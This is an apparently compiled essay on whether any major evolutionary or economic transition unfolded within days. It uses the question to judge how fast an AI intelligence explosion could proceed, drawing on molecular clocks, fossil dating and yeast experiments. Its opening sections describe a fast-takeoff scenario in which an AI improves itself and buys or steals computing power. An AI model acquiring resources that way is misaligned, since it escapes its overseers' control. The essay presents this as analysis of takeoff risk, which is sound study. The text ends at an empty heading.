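# Has a major transition ever unfolded from one day to the next? What past transitions show about fast change and the pace of an intelligence explosion

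## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and people who accept it still disagree about how long takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would last. Some expect days or weeks, while others expect years or decades. Those who expect a slower takeoff often argue that the largest changes on record, such as the evolution of complex cells, the spread of farming and the growth of industry, all took far longer than days. Whether that is true depends on which changes we count as that large and which part of each change we time.

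### Good's argument and why the pace matters

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good expected such a machine within the twentieth century and thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Turing had already thought in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser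 (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

Good's argument doesn't determine how long the process would take, which depends on how much each gain in design ability contributes to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the possibilities using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. With k below one, a chain reaction dies away. The equivalent for AI is a "fizzle", in which each further gain requires exponentially more computing power, millions of genius-level machines accomplish only a little more than one, and life goes on much as before. With k slightly above one, AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and the economy eventually doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, which still gives people some chance to react. With k well above one, an AI improves itself by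 rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky's illustration of this case includes an AI that orders custom proteins from laboratories with a 72-hour turnaround. The three cases are sketches of positions people hold, and Yudkowsky treats them as points along a spectrum.

The difference matters because people and institutions need time to respond. Over decades, legislatures can pass laws, and researchers can test each generation of systems and fix problems. If the change took days, society would have to rely on the safeguards already in place. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes more specific risks. A fast loop would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond. Each release would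 be a bigger jump from the last, so people would lose the chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate power. A few months' head start would also give a developer a much larger lead in ability than it does now. The essay notes that a weak version of the loop already exists, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems.

### What counts as a major transition

A major transition is a change in what drives further change. The term comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) that life grew more complex through a series of such changes, which altered the way living things store and transmit information. Their list, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* restates, has eight entries:

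- replicating molecules came to live inside compartments
- independent replicators joined into chromosomes
- DNA and proteins divided between them the work that RNA had done alone
- eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) arose from simpler prokaryotes
- sexual populations arose from asexual ones
- multicellular life arose from single-celled protists
- individuals formed colonies, as ants do
- human societies arose from those of earlier primates

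Major transitions are more than important novelties because they widen the range of things evolution can produce. Chromosomes are an example. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that they may have evolved simply because genes on one strand copy themselves at the same time and reach the same offspring, which reduces conflict among them. Whatever the original pressure, chromosomes then allowed organisms to build networks of genes that were impossible with loose replicators.

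The list is not settled. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, dropped sex as a separate entry and added plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. The human entry is the most doubtful. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe an ongoing controversy over whether human society is, or may become, a higher-level unit that dominates its members as an ant colony does. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compare proposed steps toward humanity with a list of major transitions by the biologist Herron. The origins of life, eukaryotic cells and complex animals match entries on Herron's list, but the origin of *Homo sapiens* does not.

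Writers on AI more often cite three human transitions: culture, farming and industry. None needed a new kind of organism, but each fits the definition. Culture let skills accumulate across generations without genetic change. Farming let people increase their food supply, and so their numbers, through their own work. Industry tied growth to machines, fuel and deliberate invention. The economist Robin Hanson used farming and industry as precedents for a gradual AI revolution in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. An intelligence explosion would belong on the same list, because the work of improving AI would pass from people to AI.

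A paradigm shift is different from a major transition, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used "paradigm shift" to mean the replacement of one framework for doing science by another, as when astronomers gave up an Earth-centred sky for a Sun-centred one. The term applies fairly strictly to a research field, including AI, when its members change their minds about what makes a good problem and a good solution. It applies only loosely to the first farms or the first cells, because no scientific community was replacing one theory with another. Kuhn also claimed that scientific revolutions become invisible because later textbooks smooth them over, but this claim concerns how people perceive change rather than how long it takes.

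### Three things "from one day to the next" can mean

The question of whether a major transition ever unfolded from one day to the next may mean whether the whole change took only days. Testing this requires defining the start and end the same way in every case. A workable start is when the new driver of change first makes a detectable difference, and a workable end is when it accounts for most further change in the population or economy concerned. People who expect a fast takeoff speak of days or weeks, so a month is a generous limit. The answer is yes only if the longest interval the dating allows is under a month, and no only if the shortest is over a month. Coarse dates can therefore rule out a transition within a month, if the start and end are much further apart than the error in the dates, but they can never confirm one.

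A weaker claim is that the decisive step took days, however long the rest took. Szathmáry divides each transition into three phases, in which the new unit forms, maintains itself and then evolves further. For plastids, these were one cell engulfing another, the engulfed cell's genes moving to the host's nucleus, and the host controlling the engulfed cell's proteins and division. Engulfment is a single event in one cell's life, while genes move between genomes over many generations, so a slow transition can easily include a quick step.

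This reading is vulnerable to hindsight, because almost any long history contains some brief event that looks crucial afterwards. Szathmáry also lists "limited" transitions, which share the usual features of major ones but never led to a great diversification of life. One example is *Paulinella*, a single-celled organism with plastids of its own. A fair test therefore requires dating the step to within weeks, showing that the later change depended on it, and checking what similar steps led to elsewhere. If most of them led to little, the step may have been necessary but did not determine the outcome, and an observer on the day could not have known whether it would lead to a major change.

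The last meaning of the question is whether people at the time could see the change progress from day to day. The evidence has to be dated records, such as logs, letters and newspapers, in which somebody notes that things differ from the day before and connects the difference to the larger change. Memoirs do not count, because their writers already know how things turned out. In this sense, the question has no answer for transitions that happened before there were human observers, and the lack of witnesses is not evidence of how fast those transitions were.

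The claim that AI takeoff will take days is about the whole transition. A historical case in which only one step was quick is not a precedent for that, though it might be a precedent for a sudden beginning.

### Doubling time, discontinuity and threshold

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of growth rate is a lasting shift in the doubling time. A threshold is a value at which a steadily changing cause starts to have a very different effect. An invented quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year shows how these differ.

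| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Discontinuity after year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Change of growth rate after year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Threshold at 20 (overflow) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 44 | 108 |

In the discontinuity case, the quantity grows 32-fold in one year, which is five doublings, or five years' progress at the old rate. It then goes back to doubling annually. When the growth rate changes, no single year stands out, but the doubling time falls permanently from a year to six months. In the threshold case, the steady series represents litres of water poured into a tank that holds 20. The amount of water follows the same smooth curve throughout, but the floor stays dry for years and then floods when the tank overflows.

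Someone who had measurements only from years 3 and 7 would see 8 and 2,048 in both of the middle cases and could not tell a jump from a faster trend. Historical records are often that sparse. The distinction matters for any forecast because in year 8 the faster trend reaches 8,192, while the series that jumped reaches only 4,096.

The first nuclear reactor crossed a real threshold. On December 2, 1942, as Yudkowsky tells it, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a uranium pile a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered one more pull of twelve inches, and this time the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. The neutron multiplication factor, k, had gone from just under one to 1.0006. This decisive step took minutes, but the whole change, from the discovery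 of fission in 1938 to working power stations in the 1950s, took well over a decade (and nuclear power is hardly a major transition in the sense above).

Doubling time also differs from what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Doubling time equals generation time divided by the number of doublings per loop, so if one AI doubles its ability every month and another improves eightfold every three months, both have a doubling time of one month. A short doubling time is therefore not by itself evidence of day-to-day change. Suppose that building each new AI system took six months and delivered 180 doublings of ability. The doubling time would be about a day, but ability would stay the same until each new system was finished and then rise by all 180 doublings at once.

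### Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3%, roughly the recent world rate, takes about 23 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people will predictably take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is further off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp"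 instead.

Christiano's definition can apply at any scale because it compares one doubling with the doubling before it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied it to estimates of world output going back to prehistory, and found two apparent cases of a doubling with no earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It had also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without any earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for these periods are sparse, and the earlier case is less certain. If the estimates hold up, the transition to farming was abrupt relative to earlier growth but still took thousands of years, so it is not a precedent for a transition that lasts days.

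The definition can also mislead in the other direction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because its share of the economy stays small until late. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 1 and quadruples every year, while the rest starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. Total output goes from 101 to 107, 122, 173 and then 369. It more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year stretch, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

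Annual output figures would come too late to track a takeoff lasting days, so its pace would have to be judged by what AI can do. Open Philanthropy defines takeoff time this way, as the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The foundation's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact, and treats a month as fast and 50 years as slow.

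## How long the great transitions in evolution took

Biologists can date only some of the transitions in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. They cannot date the first three, which produced compartments, chromosomes and the genetic code. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* calls these "necessarily speculative", because we can only guess at how the origin of life divides into steps. Later transitions are easier to date because researchers can compare the genes of living organisms from both sides of them. The best-studied transitions took between tens of millions of years and about a billion. These figures have large margins of error, and they cover whole transitions rather than single steps.

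### The assembly of complex cells

Eukaryotic cells began when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that releases energy from food. No organism from the intermediate stages survives, so researchers have to estimate the timing mostly from genes.

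The method is called a molecular clock. Genes accumulate changes over generations, so the number of differences between two species' genes roughly indicates how long ago they shared an ancestor. Fossils of known age convert the differences into years, and a "relaxed" clock allows the rate of change to vary between branches of the family tree. Gene duplications provide further dates within a branch. When a cell copies a gene twice by mistake and passes on both copies, the copies change independently, and the differences between them indicate when the duplication happened.

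In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) used this method to time the steps. They built a dated tree of life from 62 genes and 18 fossil calibrations, then used its dates to calibrate 135 smaller trees, each for a gene family that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. They estimate that the host's lineage split from its closest known archaeal relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago, that the mitochondrion's lineage split from other bacteria 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. The host's lineage therefore split off about 1.1 billion years before that ancestor, and the mitochondrion's about 0.6 billion years before it.

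Those are branch lengths, and the assembly may have taken only part of that time. If biologists found a closer living relative of the host, the first branch would shorten. The gene duplications give a better idea of the minimum time. The one that produced ARP3, a gene involved in the cell's internal skeleton, dates to between 2.90 and 2.47 billion years ago. Another, in a gene family that helps bring proteins into the mitochondrion, dates to between 2.16 and 1.94 billion years ago. These ranges are at least 310 million years apart. Kay and colleagues also found that 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin came before the mitochondrion, which was probably in place by about 2.2 billion years ago. By then the host had an elaborate skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus.

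Earlier molecular clock estimates for the split of the mitochondrion's lineage range from 2.70 to 0.91 billion years ago. The dates for individual genes also depend on the dates in the larger tree, although the time spans held up when Kay and colleagues varied the tree and the calibrations. The method would have to have failed altogether for the whole assembly to have taken only days, or even a million years.

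Molecular clock estimates are too imprecise to show how quickly a single step happened. A gene duplication happens in one cell during one round of copying, yet the estimated date for one of the early mitochondrial duplications ranges from 2.24 to 1.99 billion years ago, a span of 250 million years. The host may have taken in the bacterium in an afternoon, and the molecular clock would give the same result.

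### The rise of oxygen

Philip Donoghue, one of Kay's co-authors, told The Scientist that the mitochondrion's arrival coincided with the first substantial rise in atmospheric oxygen. That rise was an environmental change, not a major transition, but it is a useful case because geologists can date it and model its chemistry.

The main evidence for the rise of oxygen is sulphur. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light sorts sulphur atoms of different weights in an unusual pattern, which ends up in sediments. The pattern disappears once oxygen exceeds roughly a millionth of its present level. Geologists at first thought this was a one-way change that took 1 to 10 million years, according to *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*. They placed it near a boundary in South African rocks that is 2.316 billion years old, give or take 7 million years.

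Later studies found that the event was longer and more irregular. *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* (2018) reported that in Western Australia the pattern came and went from about 2.45 billion years ago until some time after 2.31 billion years ago, with different timing from South Africa and North America. Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode*, date the whole rise to between 2.43 and 2.06 billion years ago. They attribute much of its instability to phosphorus, which washed into the sea as glaciers melted, fed the microbes that produce oxygen, and later became trapped in iron minerals. Researchers still disagree about whether oxygen became permanent about 2.32 or 2.2 billion years ago. One reason, according to *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere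 and Oceans*, is that old rocks may have released sulphur with the earlier pattern into younger sediments.

Somewhere in those 370 million years there may have been a much quicker change. On several theories, the Earth's crust and upper mantle gradually lost their capacity to absorb oxygen over 100 million to a billion years, until oxygen began to build up in the air. Wogan, Catling and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event*, simulated this tipping point. Their model starts with air rich in methane, which destroys oxygen. When they cut the supply of methane by about 4%, oxygen took about 3,500 years to use up the gases that had kept it scarce, and then rose a thousandfold. An early ozone layer helped by blocking the ultraviolet light that sets off reactions between oxygen and methane. In a simulation that started with more of these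 gases, the delay was 60,000 years. In another, oxygen took about 300,000 years to reach 0.4% of the air, compared with 21% today.

This is a threshold like the overflowing tank, and crossing it still took thousands of years. The model cuts the methane supply in a single step, which probably makes the change look faster than it was. The reverse change could be quicker. In one simulation, the air lost its oxygen in about 100 years.

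### Animals and the Cambrian explosion

Fossils of many major animal groups, or phyla, first appear in rocks from the early Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee (2019), in *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion*, estimated that the explosion lasted about 20 million years and was largely over by 521 million years ago. Zhuravlev and Wood (2018), in *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, tracked 430 species with skeletons in Siberia. They found that early relatives of molluscs and brachiopods (shellfish with two hinged valves) appeared about 542 million years ago. Members of the living groups followed about 537 million years ago and did not diversify greatly until about 522 million years ago. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* (2016) describes a popular view, inspired by Stephen Jay Gould's book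 *Wonderful Life*, in which the phyla appeared almost instantaneously, but both studies found far longer durations.

A lineage's oldest fossil gives only its minimum age, because a lineage has to exist for some time before it has recognisable features that fossilise. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines revised fossil dates with a molecular clock. Its main analysis dates the first animals to between 599 and 590 million years ago, and the first bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side) to between 578 and 568 million years ago. Most phyla originated around the start of the Cambrian or during it, roughly 50 million years or more after the first animals.

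The dates of the rocks are also uncertain, sometimes by more than their stated errors. One of Carlisle's calibrations has an error of only 0.66 million years. Another relies on the Lantian fossils in China, which geologists once dated to 635.5 million years ago, with an error of 0.6 million. Geologists now date them to 602 million years ago, with an error of 7 million, a revision more than fifty times the original error.

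In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) used 203 genes and 2,232 physical characters to estimate how fast animals evolved. The rates of genetic and physical change both peaked before the Cambrian or at its very beginning, generally at about ten times the background rate. Some branches were faster, and the one leading to arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) changed about 90 times as fast as the average branch. They conclude that the origin of animal body plans may have required tens of millions of years of raised rates rather than an exceptional burst. They have no confidence in the apparent slowdown after about 500 to 400 million years ago, because their sample has few young branches and the estimate for a long branch averages out any variation along it. The same averaging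 could hide short bursts during the peak.

Trilobites are the hardest case to explain as gradual evolution. They appear abruptly in the fossil record about 521 million years ago, and researchers have generally assumed a long earlier history that left no fossils. Holmes and Budd (2022), in *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution*, doubt this because it would require different trilobite lineages to have evolved hard, mineralised parts independently. If they are right, trilobites arose quickly by geological standards, under which a few hundred thousand years is a short time.

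### What "sudden" means in geology

Mud on the deep-sea floor often builds up by only a centimetre or so in a thousand years, and burrowing animals mix the top several centimetres, so shells that lie side by side in a thin layer may have belonged to animals that lived thousands of years apart. When geologists call a change instantaneous, they mean it was too short to resolve, and a geological instant can easily span tens of thousands of years, or millions of days.

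A trait that spread in a week would therefore leave the same evidence as one that spread over 10,000 years, since either would be absent from one layer and common in the next. The fossil record can neither confirm nor rule out that such a step took days. Some steps are certainly quick, but the evidence for this comes from living populations. Biologists have watched yeast evolve many-celled clusters within weeks in the laboratory.

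This ambiguity was central to the debate over punctuated equilibrium. In *Punctuated Equilibria*, Eldredge and Gould (1972) objected to phyletic gradualism, their name for the belief that a new species forms when a whole population changes slowly and evenly across its range. Palaeontologists who believed this expected unbroken series of intermediate fossils and blamed gaps on the poor quality of the record. Eldredge and Gould argued that most new species form in small, isolated populations at the edge of the ancestor's range, which are unlikely to leave fossils while they are changing. If the new species later spreads into the ancestor's territory, it appears fully formed in the fossil record there. "Many breaks in the fossil record are real", they wrote. They also thought textbooks had trained palaeontologists to see every break as missing data, so breaks could never count as evidence against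 gradualism.

Gould said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that a species may take thousands of years to form. This counts as "sudden" in his theory because it is a tiny fraction of one percent of the millions of years of stability that follow. *Punctuated Equilibrium at Twenty* gives a few hundred to a thousand years. Some of the confusion comes from the word "gradual", which, as *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* points out, can describe either the mode of evolution (how change happens) or its tempo (how fast it happens). A population can change through a long series of small inherited differences in a geological instant.

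Eldredge and Gould's theory of punctuated equilibrium has held up only in part. Surveys of hundreds of fossil lineages found that somewhat over a third stayed stable throughout and about a tenth showed a sustained trend, while most of the rest wandered or followed more complicated patterns. There is much less evidence on whether change happens mostly when species split. Even if the theory were entirely right, it would be a precedent for new species forming over centuries or millennia, not for new kinds of life.

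### Why measured rates fall as the interval grows

Palaeontologists often measure the rate of evolution in darwins, the change in the natural logarithm of size per million years. In 1983 Philip Gingerich compared rates from studies that ranged from laboratory experiments to fossil sequences, and found that rates were lower when measured over longer intervals. Peter Sadler had reported the same effect for sediments in 1981. Sediment arrives in bursts separated by long pauses and erosion, so a flood deposits mud far faster than the average over a million years.

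*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) compiled 503 rates of biological evolution, ranging from 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins. Measured rates decline as the time span they cover grows, and *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates* (2015) describes this pattern in the genes of viruses, bacteria and animals.

An invented lizard shows how a burst disappears. The species is 100 millimetres long and has a new generation every two years. In five generations it grows to 110 millimetres, and then it stays that size for the rest of a million years. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953, which gives these rates:

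| Time since the burst began | Length at the end | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 110 mm | 9,530 |
| 1,000 years | 110 mm | 95 |
| 100,000 years | 110 mm | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 years | 110 mm | 0.095 |

The measured rate falls 100,000-fold, although the lizard's history is the same in every row. Someone who had only the first and last fossils would get 0.095 darwins, the same rate as if the species had grown by 0.00002 millimetres in each of 500,000 generations. If the lizard had later shrunk back to 100 millimetres, the measured rate would be zero.

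There is also a biological reason to expect fast starts. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* (2013) notes that a population with plenty of genetic variation responds quickly to selection at first, then slows as selection uses up that variation.

O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue instead, in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, that most of the pattern comes from error. Suppose the lizard never changes, but two samples differ by 1% because the samples are small. If they are a year apart, the apparent rate is about 9,950 darwins, higher than the rate of the real burst. If they are a million years apart, it is about 0.01 darwins. The size of the error doesn't depend on the interval, so dividing it by the interval produces a curve that is steep at short intervals and flattens at long ones.

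To test this, O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted the formula *h*/*t* + *mt* + *b* to five published sets of rates, including Gingerich's, where *t* is the interval, *h*/*t* is the part they attribute to error, *mt* is a steady trend and *b* is a constant rate. The error term accounted for much of the rate at short intervals in all five. They then shuffled the data, pairing each amount of change with a random interval. In the largest set, with 5,886 comparisons of body size, the formula explained 86.9% of the variation in the real data and an average of 85.6% in the shuffled data. For the rates of genetic change in one set, it fitted the shuffled data noticeably worse than the real data, so some of that pattern may be real.

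The test shows that the amount of change in these data has little to do with the length of the interval, but it doesn't show that the changes are errors. The invented lizard has the same curve without any measurement error, because its size stops changing after the burst. Real populations whose body size fluctuates within limits would produce something similar. O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledge that the data can't be used to determine how much of the scatter comes from measurement and how much is real variation, and they recommend comparing rates over equal intervals.

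On either explanation, evolution that was slow on average over a million years may still have been fast at times, and a high rate over ten years is no evidence that evolution has sped up. Antikythera argues that the increasing frequency of major transitions is not just an artefact of our hazy view of the distant past, because each transition produces better learners. Some of the apparent acceleration must be an artefact, since older dates have wider errors and researchers measure older events over longer intervals. But this can hardly explain all of it, because complex cells took hundreds of millions of years to assemble even on a cautious reading of the gene dates, while the transition to farming took thousands of years.

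### An extinction that began in a day

The Chicxulub impact is the clearest case of global change within a day. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across hit what is now the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico, and about three quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

The fossils alone did not make this extinction look sudden. Ammonites, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, seemed to dwindle well before the impact until further searches on the coast of the Bay of Biscay turned up specimens close to the boundary layer. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps had explained in 1982 why the fossil record can mislead in this way. Fossils are rare, so the last one found is almost never from the last animal that lived. If a species leaves one discoverable fossil every 100,000 years on average, its last fossil will be about 100,000 years older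 than its extinction. For a species ten times rarer, the gap will be about a million years. Species that died out together therefore seem to disappear one by one, the rarest first. Similarly, groups that originated together seem to appear one by one, because their first fossils come late by different amounts. The pattern of first appearances in the Cambrian, whether staggered or sudden, is therefore weak evidence about whether there was a burst.

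Geologists know from physics that the impact was quick. An asteroid of that size opens a crater within minutes and sends out waves and hot debris within hours, and the debris forms a recognisable layer around the world. Radiometric dating could not show that the impact was this quick, because its errors run to thousands of years. The origins of complex cells and animals left no comparable trace that would let us work out how fast a single step happened.

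Even here, only the asteroid impact and the first wave of destruction took a day. Much of the killing probably came during the following months and years, when dust, soot and sulphur blocked sunlight and cooled the planet. Mammals had already lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years, but they still needed hundreds of thousands of years after the impact to evolve much larger species, and the diversity of life as a whole took millions of years to recover.

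## Evolutionary transitions watched in the laboratory and the field

Rocks and dates estimated from genes can't show whether a step in evolution took days, but biologists can watch living populations change. In experimental evolution, researchers keep microbes under fixed conditions for hundreds or thousands of generations and freeze samples so they can later find out when a trait first appeared. Burnetti and Ratcliff (2022), in *Experimental evolution is not just for model organisms*, compare the usual way of studying evolution to working out what happened in April from half a second in October. Experiments avoid that problem but favor fast changes, because researchers pick organisms and conditions in which they expect something to happen, and can only observe changes that fit into a research career. The examples should therefore be judged by how much of a transition they cover and how much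 of their speed came from the experimenter.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After the first week they spun the tubes in a centrifuge for ten seconds instead of letting them stand. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so the procedure discarded most single cells. After 60 daily transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters of attached cells dominated all ten populations. A second experiment with five more populations had the same outcome.

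The change needs only one mutation. Yeast reproduces by budding, and a gene called ACE2 switches on other genes that separate the daughter cell from its mother. Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, found ACE2 mutations in five of the ten lineages. When they deleted ACE2 from the single-celled ancestor, it grew as snowflakes. When they gave an evolved snowflake strain one working copy, it grew as single cells again. Snowflakes can appear in as little as seven days.

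A cluster of cells is a new kind of individual only if natural selection starts to act on whole clusters. To test this, the 2012 team took yeast that had already evolved clusters and gave it 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle before each transfer. After 35 transfers, the clusters given only five minutes settled about 20% faster than the others. They also delayed reproduction until they were more than twice the size at which their ancestors reproduced. These are traits of whole clusters. Some cells also began to die early, creating weak points where branches could break off to form new clusters. Ratcliff and colleagues compare this to the division of labour between reproductive cells and the rest of the body, although dying cells never made up more than 2% of the total.

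The way snowflakes grow also happens to prevent much of the conflict that can break up a group. Every branch descends from the one cell at its base, so the cells in a new cluster are nearly always close genetic copies of each other. In a model of a 16-cell cluster that is half mutant, every snowflake offspring is either all mutant or all normal. If clusters formed by random clumping, only 0.6% of the offspring would be all mutant, and selection could hardly pick out a mutation that helped the cluster.

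If we count only the yeast in one tube, this comes close to a whole transition within a month. The first snowflakes appeared within one to four weeks, and by day 60 clusters had taken over and selection was acting on them. The published timings don't show whether the takeover took more or less than a month. But few biologists would count this as the whole transition to multicellular life, and Ratcliff and colleagues write only of the "first crucial steps". They note that complex bodies with clearly different cell types took millions of years to evolve.

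The yeast is better evidence that an important step can take days. A mutation in one cell started the change, and everything the clusters later evolved depended on it. However, many-celled organisms have evolved from single-celled ones dozens of times, and only five lineages (animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae) went on to complex multicellularity. Someone who saw the first snowflake cluster would therefore have had little reason to expect it to lead to anything as complex as a mushroom.

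Much of the speed came from the settling procedure. Under it, snowflakes were 34% fitter than single cells, but without it they appeared to be about 10% less fit. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, a later paper on the same yeast, stresses that settling selection is a tool for selecting directly on size and isn't meant to copy any particular condition in nature.

### A thousand days of selection for size

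Snowflake yeast clusters break apart once they reach a couple of hundred cells. In National Geographic's *Evolving globs of yeast may unlock mysteries of multicellular life*, the palaeontologist Andy Knoll says the real question is how to get stable clusters of hundreds of thousands of cells or more.

Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues began a longer experiment in 2018 to find out, and reported it in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023). They set up 15 lines of yeast and deleted ACE2 at the start, so every line began as snowflakes. Five lines could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could grow with or without it. The team selected for fast settling every day for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. In the lines that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and the largest were over a millimetre across. The other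 ten lines stayed microscopic. Oxygen doesn't reach far into a large cluster, so growing bigger has a drawback for yeast that uses oxygen.

The large clusters evolved because their cells gradually became longer. At first this helped only a little, by letting the cells pack more loosely and put less strain on the bonds between them. Once cells were about two and a half times as long as they were wide, cluster size rose steeply. Branches now wrapped around one another, so a cluster held together even when some of its bonds broke. Bozdag and colleagues then engineered yeast with longer and longer cells and found the same pattern. Crossing this threshold still took the evolving lines hundreds of days of strong selection, and even then they had not evolved tissues or organs.

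A much faster change had gone unnoticed in the same tubes. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the lines to day 1,000. The ancestor had two copies of each chromosome. By day 50, yeast with roughly four copies dominated all ten lines, and this yeast was still present at day 1,000. Doubling the genome makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger.

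When the team put engineered four-copy and two-copy clusters together under settling selection, the four-copy clusters rose from 53% to 82% of the population in three days, which quadrupled their ratio to the two-copy clusters. At that rate, the descendants of a single four-copy cluster among 400,000, roughly the number in one of these populations at the start, would make up half the population in about four weeks. This is consistent with the experiment.

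Selection accounts for the speed here too. When the researchers grew the two-copy ancestors for 70 days on agar plates, where smaller clusters do better, all of them stayed mostly two-copy. Of 40 populations of four-copy yeast from day 1,000 grown the same way, 22 lost chromosomes. Genome doubling is not itself a major transition, but it may have made later steps easier. Yeast with four copies often gains or loses single chromosomes, and Tong and colleagues found such changes in 24 of 25 strains that had spontaneously lost the ability to form visible clusters.

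Kai Tong describes in *A long-term evolution experiment for whole-genome duplication* how the group discovered the duplication. In the summer of 2022, Ozan Bozdag noticed that many mutations in the evolved yeast had a frequency of about 25%, when yeast with two copies of its genome should show 50% or 100%. Bozdag suggested that the yeast had four copies. Tong doubted it for several days, because earlier experiments had found that four-copy yeast soon goes back to two. By then the group had worked with these strains for years, and the doubled cell size had puzzled them since the laboratory's original snowflake experiment. They handled and transferred the population every day, but did not notice one of its biggest genetic changes until long after it happened.

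### Algae and their predators

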